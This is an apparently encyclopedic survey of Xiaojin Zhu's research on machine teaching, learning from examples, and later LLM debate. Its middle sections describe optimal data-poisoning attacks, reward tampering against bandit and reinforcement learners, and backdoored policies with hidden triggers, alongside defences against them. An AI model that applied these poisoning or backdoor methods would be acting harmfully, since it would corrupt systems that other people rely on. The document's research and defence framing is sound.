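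A set of 1, 3 and 6 examples, which matches the true proportions, also totals ten but does worse, scoring 4.51 against 2.65 on Zhu's measure, where lower is better. Random sets of ten averaged 4.97. The teacher has to exaggerate the true proportions to offset what the learner already believes. For some learners whose beliefs are hard to change, the best option is not to teach at all.

Zhu's *Machine Teaching* (2015), which won the "Blue Sky Ideas" prize, brought the problem to a wider audience. It is written as a Socratic dialogue and presents the subject both as new mathematics for computer scientists and as a way to improve education and staff training. The University of Wisconsin–Madison article *Machine teaching research unites computer sciences, psychology* credits Zhu with coining the term "machine teaching", but the university's main version of the article leaves this out.

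### The teaching dimension of linear learners

One open problem in Zhu's prize talk was to extend teaching dimension to the learners people actually use. In the classic theory, the teaching dimension is infinite if the threshold can be any real number, because any two examples still leave infinitely many thresholds between them. But a support vector machine puts its boundary in the middle of the gap, so two examples at equal distances from the target threshold are enough to teach it.

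Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, solved the problem for learners that minimise:

Σ loss(xᵢ · θ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The second term is regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero with strength λ. The results cover ridge regression, which predicts numbers, and support vector machines and logistic regression, which predict classes. Hrag Gorune Ohannessian was a co-author of the conference version, and the journal version followed in 2016. Unlike the classic worst-case figure, these numbers are for each target separately. Fractions inside ⌈ ⌉ round up:

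| Learner | Exact parameters, no offset | Exact parameters, with offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Support vector machine | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/τ⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/(2τ)⌉ | 1 | 2 |

The offset is a constant added to the prediction, w* is the target's parameters excluding the offset, and τ is a constant of about 0.28. The two formulas with an offset are correct except for a small rounding effect.

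With no offset, λ = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 10, ridge regression needs one example, a support vector machine needs ten and logistic regression needs 36. In ridge regression, one example with an exaggerated label can cancel the pull towards zero. In the other two methods, each example can counter only a limited amount of that pull, so a stronger pull or a larger target requires more examples. If only the decision boundary matters, either of these two methods needs just one example.

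None of the values in the table depend on the number of features, whereas the VC dimension, the usual measure of how much random data a linear classifier needs, grows with each added feature. But Liu and Zhu let the teacher invent any example, including ones that match no real photograph or document. In 2018, Yuzhe Ma, Nowak, Philippe Rigollet, Xuezhou Zhang and Zhu studied a teacher who can only remove examples from a random training set. They proved that two simple learners can learn better from the smaller set than from the full one.

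### Lessons for people

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine teaching holds the power to illuminate human learning* (2015), Zhu said that machine teaching "will give us optimal, personalized lessons for real, human students". He wondered whether five really good questions could replace 20. His team included Rogers, Nowak, Mutlu and Martina Rau, an educational psychologist at Wisconsin.

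By then Zhu had one encouraging experiment. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Zhu, Łukasz Kopeć and Bradley Love taught people to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. They represented the learner with a standard psychological model in which people compare a new item with examples they remember. They fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, which gave a learner with limited memory retrieval, then raised one parameter tenfold to make a high-capacity version.

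The computer designed sets of 20 training examples for each version. For the limited learner, the best set put all the examples in two clumps far from the boundary, with a predicted error of 24.5 per cent. Two clumps close to the boundary gave 39.7 per cent, worse than the 33.2 per cent for random sets. For the high-capacity learner, both arrangements gave 21.6 per cent, the lowest error possible on this noisy task. So the examples nearest the boundary, which suit an ideal learner, should teach people poorly.

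Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of training set: far clumps, near clumps, evenly spread examples or random ones. After 20 training items, everyone classified 60 test items without feedback. People did best with the set designed for the limited learner. In the slides for his prize talk, *Machine Teaching* (2015), Zhu gives their accuracy as 72.5 per cent, against 69.8 per cent with random examples. The difference is statistically significant but small, and smaller than the model predicted. The task was also only sorting lines, which is much simpler than learning a school subject.

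*Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice* (Sen, Patel and colleagues, 2018) came closer to real teaching. Ayon Sen was working with Zhu, and Rau, Rogers and Nowak were also co-authors. Chemistry students need to see at a glance whether a Lewis structure, drawn with letters and dots, and a space-filling model, drawn with coloured balls, show the same molecule. The group chose the 142 most common molecules from textbooks and websites, and described each diagram by the features people notice most, using 27 features for one kind of diagram and 24 for the other.

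They then trained a neural network to imitate students on this task. After each answer, they retrained it several times on the last few problems to mimic human memory. To find a good practice sequence, a program tried small changes to a starting sequence, kept the one that most reduced the network's test errors, and repeated this until no change helped.

People who practised with this sequence did better on the final test than people who used a random sequence or one by an expert in the subject, though they made more mistakes during practice. Sen and colleagues called this a "desirable difficulty", meaning that harder practice led to better learning. One reason the expert's sequence did worse may be the expert blind spot, since someone who reads these diagrams without effort may not know what a beginner finds hard. Rau, Sen and Zhu took up this problem in a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning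 to Overcome the Expert Blind Spot for Perceptual Fluency*. Cooper Borkenhagen, Sen and colleagues applied machine teaching to learning to read in *Enhancing generalization through an optimized sequential curriculum*.

The approach has worked less well elsewhere. In a 2018 paper subtitled "a work in progress", Robert Nosofsky, Craig Sanders, Zhu and Mark McDaniel used a psychological model to look for the best examples for teaching types of rock. The model made some correct predictions, but people also departed from it systematically.

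### When the teacher doesn't know the learner

The rock study illustrates the main objection to machine teaching, which is that the teacher has to know how the learner learns. Zhu called this "a strong assumption" in a footnote to the 2013 paper. Rogers told the university that the method needs a model of the learner that makes concrete, quantitative predictions. No such model exists for most school subjects, let alone one for each pupil. Zhu answered in his 2015 talk that a "good enough" model is fine. The experiments with lines and molecules support his claim for narrow tasks.

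How accurate the teacher's model of the learner must be depends on the case. For example, a ridge regression learner with one parameter θ and regularization strength λ estimates θ as xy / (x² + λ) from an example x with label y. Suppose the target is θ = 1 and the teacher believes λ = 1. The correctly labeled example (1, 1) gives only ½, so the teacher raises the label to 2, which gives exactly 1. But if the learner's λ is really 2, the example (1, 2) gives ⅔.

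Zhu and colleagues suggest two ways to fix this. The teacher can ask the learner for predictions along the way and estimate λ from the answers. Alternatively, a learner that knows what the teacher assumed can convert the example to (1, 3) and still arrive at 1. Zhu's co-authors Adish Singla, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and Sandra Zilles, of the University of Regina, have both worked on teaching theory. In Zilles's work, teacher and learner share an order of preference among the possible models, which can reduce the number of examples needed. Such agreements must be limited, because if the two could number all the examples and models, the fifth example could stand for the fifth model and the learner would learn nothing from the example's content.

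Sanjoy Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu, Stefanos Poulis and Zhu addressed the objection most directly in 2019 by studying a teacher that knows nothing about the learner's algorithm or the models it considers. They proved that such a teacher can do no better than random examples if it never checks on the learner. If the teacher can see the learner's current predictions and choose further examples from the learner's mistakes, it can find a training set close to the smallest possible. This answers the objection well for software, but the teacher has to test the learner on a great many items, which is less practical with a child.

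Teaching a class is harder because one lesson has to serve learners who differ. Zhu, Ji Liu and Manuel Lopes studied this in 2017 by choosing the training set that works best for the worst-off learner. They showed that splitting the class into sections helps, but that one learner per section isn't necessarily the best division, presumably because every section needs its own lesson.

Laurent Lessard, Xuezhou Zhang and Zhu dealt with the order of examples in another 2019 paper. Their learner adjusts its model a little after each example. They used optimal control to find the shortest sequence of examples that would steer the model to the target. The best sequences can take the model along a roundabout path and still need far fewer examples than those from simpler methods. This is useful for learners that are sensitive to order, as people are, but it does not answer the main objection, because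 the teacher now also needs to know the learner's starting point and step size.

### Work since 2024

At NeurIPS 2024, Zhu returned to teaching groups of learners, in a paper with Shubham Bharti, Stephen Wright and Singla. Their learners use behaviour cloning, copying a demonstrator's action in each situation. Each learner looks for a linear rule that fits the demonstrations, but different learners may settle on different rules. The teacher has to find the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches all of them the right behaviour. This relaxes the known-learner assumption, since the teacher needs to know only which family the learner belongs to. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard when there are more than two actions, so they also gave a fast method that finds a set provably not too much larger than the smallest. Zhu's 2025 conference papers are on other subjects.

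Other researchers have continued to study how to teach people. *L-WISE* (2024) uses neural networks to select and alter images so that people learn new visual categories more easily. The motivation is the many hours that pathologists and radiologists spend learning to recognise diseases. Because these networks can predict and influence how people see images, they might serve as the "good enough" model of the learner for tasks where psychologists have no simple formula.

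## Adversarial learning, games and recent work on language models

Machine teaching becomes data poisoning when an attacker chooses the examples, altering the training data so that the learner ends up with the model the attacker wants. If a program averages nine readings and gets 10, an attacker who can add a tenth reading of any size can move the average to any value. Raising it to 12, for example, takes a reading of 30, because (9 × 10 + 30) / 10 = 12.

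The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is much harder to move. If the nine readings are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, the median is 10 with or without the 30, and a reading of 3,000 wouldn't change it either. This protection fails when there are enough bad readings. For example, nine readings of 30 added to the original nine move the median to 21.

### The strongest attack on a training set

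Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov had already poisoned support vector machines in 2012, changing one training point at a time. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, asked what the best possible attack would be. Their attacker solves this problem:

minimise R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀), where θ̂ = A(D)

D₀ is the original training set, D the altered one and A the learner's algorithm. R measures how far the resulting model is from what the attacker wants, and E measures how much the attacker changed the data. This is the teaching problem, except that effort is now measured as the distance from the original data.

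Shike Mei and Zhu solved this problem for support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression, using invented goals for the attacker. With data on 1,600 wines, the goal was to make alcohol look like the only thing that makes a wine good. The best attack required an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler one. With 4,601 emails, the goal was to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit", which took an effort of 232 with the best attack and 390 with the simpler one.

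The third case used the number of days Lake Mendota, in Madison, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. That number falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend. The best attack adjusts every year's figure if effort is the sum of the squared changes, but makes a large change to only the last year's figure if effort is the sum of the absolute changes.

Mei and Zhu ultimately wanted to improve defences, and they argued that analysts can use the strongest attack to decide where to look. In the lake example, analysts should check the extreme years first. This works well against the attack on a single year, but much less well against the one that spreads small changes over the whole century. Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm, as the teacher must in machine teaching.

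Scott Alfeld, Zhu and Paul Barford extended this work to forecasting models in 2016, and the next year studied defences against attackers who alter the data given to a trained model. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Alfeld as Zhu's doctoral student, graduating in 2017, and he went on to teach at Amherst College. The project doesn't list Mei or the other younger co-authors below, but it also omits Andrew Goldberg, so their absence is weak evidence about who advised them.

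### Learning as a system to steer

Many learners update their model after each example, so an attacker can plan a whole sequence of changes. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, described this with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time:

w_(t+1) = f(w_t, u_t)

The state w_t is the current model, the control input u_t is the next piece of training data, and the dynamics f are the learning algorithm. If the learner computes a running average, the state is the average and the number of readings so far. A reading of 30 then changes the state from (10, 9) to (12, 10). The attacker incurs a penalty for tampering at each step, and a final penalty if the model isn't the desired one. A learner that trains once on a complete dataset is the one-step case.

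This view also covers learners that make decisions. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, such as which advertisement to show. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also change the situation it faces next, and it must find a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns high reward over time. An attacker can change the rewards before they reach the learner. For a bandit, the state includes how often the learner has chosen each option and the average reward it has received from each.

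Kwang-Sung Jun, Lihong Li, Yuzhe Ma and Zhu had studied that attack the same year. They found that the total tampering needed to make two standard bandit algorithms favour a chosen option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Ma, Xuezhou Zhang, Wen Sun and Zhu turned to reinforcement learning in 2019, and in 2021 Ma, Zhu and others studied attacks on cars' collision-warning systems.

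Zhu acknowledged that writing an attack as a control problem doesn't make it easy to solve, since real learning algorithms are complicated and the attacker may not know them fully. The view also largely leaves out game theory, so it does little to account for a defender who reacts. As a general defence, he suggested limiting how much control any outsider has over the learner. The costs in the control problem are supposed to reflect how easily people would notice the tampering, but Ayon Sen, Zhu, Erin Marshall and Robert Nowak reported in 2020 that the popular measures of this for images match human perception poorly.

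### Finding bad labels with a few trusted ones

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes a method for finding wrong labels in a training set with the help of a few items whose labels an expert has verified. These trusted items are too few to train a good model on. The method looks for the smallest set of label changes after which the retrained model gets the trusted items right and matches the changed labels. An expert then checks the items whose labels the method proposes changing.

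One test used German loan applications, where earlier research had found bias against younger applicants. The training set had 340 applications, 96 of them mislabeled, and there were 40 trusted items. The method found the wrong labels more accurately than three other methods. However, the "correct" decisions came from a classifier trained on 620 older applicants, so the test shows that the method can recover a known rule, but not that it can find unfairness when the fair decision is unknown.

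In another test, a neural network labelled 400 images of digits after seeing only blurred versions, and got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted images, the method corrected more than half of these errors in fewer than 200 attempts.

The method needs a learner whose training problem has a single best solution, which rules out ordinary deep networks. It can also flag correct labels as wrong. If the true boundary is curved and the learner can fit only straight lines, the model will misclassify some trusted items however good the data is. The 2018 paper had no theorem about how many bad labels the method finds. Xiaomin Zhang, Zhu and Po-Ling Loh later worked on provable debugging for linear regression in a 2021 article listed on Zhu's dblp page.

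### Reinforcement learning from corrupted data

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), by Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen, Zhu and Sun, proves what a learner can still achieve under attack. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, watches everything the learner does, and can change rewards and outcomes at will in a fraction ε of the training episodes.

No algorithm can guarantee a policy closer to the best one than some multiple of ε, even with unlimited data, because the attacker can make one environment look like another that calls for a different policy. The learner must then do badly in at least one of them. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, gets within order √ε of the best policy if the false rewards are bounded. A version by Zhu and his colleagues, which filters out suspicious data, gets within order ε^(1/4) even if the false rewards are unbounded.

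These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. Ignoring constants, the three figures are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.32 when 1 per cent of episodes are corrupted. The proofs also assume that long-run reward is a linear function of known features. A neural-network version did well on simulated robots, which suggests that the method works better in practice than in the worst case.

The same four researchers then studied a learner that can't experiment and has only a fixed set of records, such as past medical decisions. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the unavoidable loss is of order dHε, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps in an episode. The extra factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on whatever the data covers least. If the records cover 100 combinations of situation and action equally, an attacker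 who can alter 1 per cent of the records can replace everything the learner knows about one combination.

Their method comes close to this limit. It needs to know how much of the data is corrupt unless the records cover everything well, and they proved that no method can avoid this in general when coverage is patchy. This is a problem in practice because a victim rarely knows the size of the attack. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Zhang, 2023) extended the approach beyond linear problems, but its guarantee also assumes a known level of corruption.

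### Backdoored policies

Sometimes the attacker supplies a policy that is already trained. A backdoored policy works normally until a hidden trigger appears in its observations, such as a small patch in the corner of a screen. In 2022, Shubham Bharti, Xuezhou Zhang, Adish Singla and Zhu proposed a defence for users who lack the resources to train a replacement. According to Zhu's list at UW–Madison, it lets them use the policy safely without retraining.

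The user first runs the policy in a clean environment and records which directions the observations normally vary in. The defence then removes anything outside those directions from each new observation before passing it to the policy. If the trigger lies outside them, and the user has collected enough clean observations, the cleaned policy is provably close to the best one even when the attacker shows the trigger. A trigger made of ordinary-looking features would get through. *PolicyGuard* (2026) cites this defence and tries to detect backdoors step by step while the policy is running.

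A common objection to all this research is that real attackers know much less than the ones in the theorems. This is mostly a strength for a defence, since a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who doesn't, although the learner may be too cautious or the guarantee too weak to be useful. The objection is more serious for attacks, because one that needs perfect knowledge may never happen. Amin Rakhsha, Xuezhou Zhang, Zhu and Singla partly answered the objection in 2021 by studying attackers who initially know neither the learner nor the environment.

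### Changing the game

When several learners interact, an attacker or a designer can change the game they are playing. Zhu studied this mainly with Young Wu, Jeremy McMahan and his Wisconsin colleague Qiaomin Xie. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how redesigning a game can change what players do. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If a player is fined 2.1 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for defecting against a defector, cooperating is always better. It earns 3 rather than 2.9 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −0.1 against a defector. Once both players cooperate, nobody pays a fine, so the change costs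 almost nothing to maintain. Ma, Wu and Zhu studied this kind of redesign in 2022 for players who learn by repeated play.

At ICML 2024, Wu, McMahan, Chen, Yudong Chen, Zhu and Xie studied how to find the smallest change to a game's payoffs that makes a target equilibrium the only one. If there were others, players might settle on one of those instead. The target can include random choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable player loses. The mathematics is the same whether a regulator or a saboteur changes the payoffs, and Zhu's group has published papers framed both ways.

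Zhu and his Wisconsin colleague Kirthevasan Kandasamy have used incentives to get honest data. Suppose several laboratories want to estimate the same quantity and each measurement costs money. If they simply pool their data, a laboratory can take a few measurements, invent the rest and still receive everyone else's. In 2023, Yiding Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy proposed a solution that adds noise to the data each laboratory receives, and adds more the more its own submission differs from the others'. Honest reporting then becomes an equilibrium, and the total cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

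Alex Clinton joined them for two papers in 2025, one on participants with different costs and the other on rewarding truthful data with a statistical test that compares whole distributions.

### Competing influencers and value alignment

*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Yancheng Zhu, Jin-Yi Cai and Xiaojin Zhu, 2025) models several people trying to poison the same learner in different directions as a game. Each influencer sends a message, the receiver takes a weighted sum of the messages, and each influencer wants the result to be close to a private target.

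They proved that if the targets all differ, then in every equilibrium without random choices, at most one influencer sends a message other than the minimum or maximum allowed. For example, two influencers can each send any number from 0 to 6, and the receiver averages them. If their targets are on opposite sides of 3, one sends 0 and the other sends 6, so the average is 3 regardless of the exact targets. If the targets are 1 and 2, the first sends 0 and the second sends 4. The average is then 2, which is the second influencer's target, even though the number it sent is on the other side of 3.

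The application is value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Language models commonly learn these from people who compare pairs of responses. Wu and colleagues simulated two such people with true positions of −0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, each labelling 10,000 pairs. The system learned a single position from all the labels:

| Round | First person claims | Second person claims | Position learned |
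|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| First responds | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| Second responds | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| First responds again | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

After that, neither could do better. The first person ended up closer to the target than if both had been honest, and the second ended up further away. The final position depends more on the limits of the scale than on what either person believes.

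Wu and colleagues conclude that rational people have an incentive to exaggerate their values in alignment data, and that future systems should remove that incentive. The argument is sound for people who know how the system combines labels and can see and respond to its output. Paid raters who never see the output have little reason to exaggerate, but people in an organised campaign might. The experiment had no human participants.

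In one dimension, the median is again a well-known remedy. If three people have targets of 1, 2 and 5, honest reports give a median of 2. The person whose target is 5 can claim 6 without changing the median, and can change it only by claiming less than 2, which moves it further from 5. Such a rule is much harder to find for the many-dimensional outputs of a language model.

### Debate or a vote

Some developers run several copies of a language model that answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked in *Debate or Vote* how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers. Zhu had earlier worked with Yixuan (Sharon) Li, his Wisconsin co-author, on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data.

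They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The figures are average accuracy in per cent, and the debate row gives the best of nine set-ups for each model:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Best debate | 73.77 | 69.90 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.91 | 72.42 |

Voting's higher average on Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99 per cent and the version of debate with the highest average scored 76. Without that benchmark, the same version of debate is slightly ahead, by 73.4 to 73.2 per cent. On Llama, voting still leads without arithmetic. Debate therefore seems rarely worth its extra computation on questions like these.

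Choi and colleagues also explain why. In their model, each copy has a degree of belief in every possible answer and adds to it whenever another copy gives that answer. If you draw a ball at random from an urn with three white balls and two black ones, then put it back with another of the same colour, the share of white balls goes up or down, but on average it stays at three-fifths. Debate can likewise move the copies towards the right answer or away from it, but their expected belief in it doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

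Voting improves the odds. If five independent copies each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the copies count answers and ignore arguments, because good arguments are the main reason to expect debate to help. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But these models were small, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument. In a test of a 32-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, voting again matched or slightly beat debate. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2 to 82.4 per cent.

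The theory suggests that debate needs a bias towards correct answers to improve accuracy. When each copy of Qwen adopted the previous round's majority answer 30 per cent of the time, the accuracy of two-round debate rose from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still just below that of a plain vote. Preventing copies from changing correct answers raised accuracy above 80 per cent, but this requires knowing the correct answer.

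### Public statements on risk

Zhu's documented statements about the dangers of AI mostly concern learners that take in bad data. In 2015, Mei and Zhu expected poisoning to increase as cars, smart houses and robots kept learning from their surroundings. In the 2021 policy gradient paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that growing autonomy brings machines closer to general intelligence but also makes them easier to corrupt. Their examples include a chatbot that a small group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks.

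In July 2023 he gave two campus talks on broader subjects. One was called "Of Parrots and Monkeys: A Behind the Scenes Tour Through AI", and the other was about the university's contributions to AI and access to it. In May 2024 he gave a talk in his own field, on the robustness of reinforcement learning.
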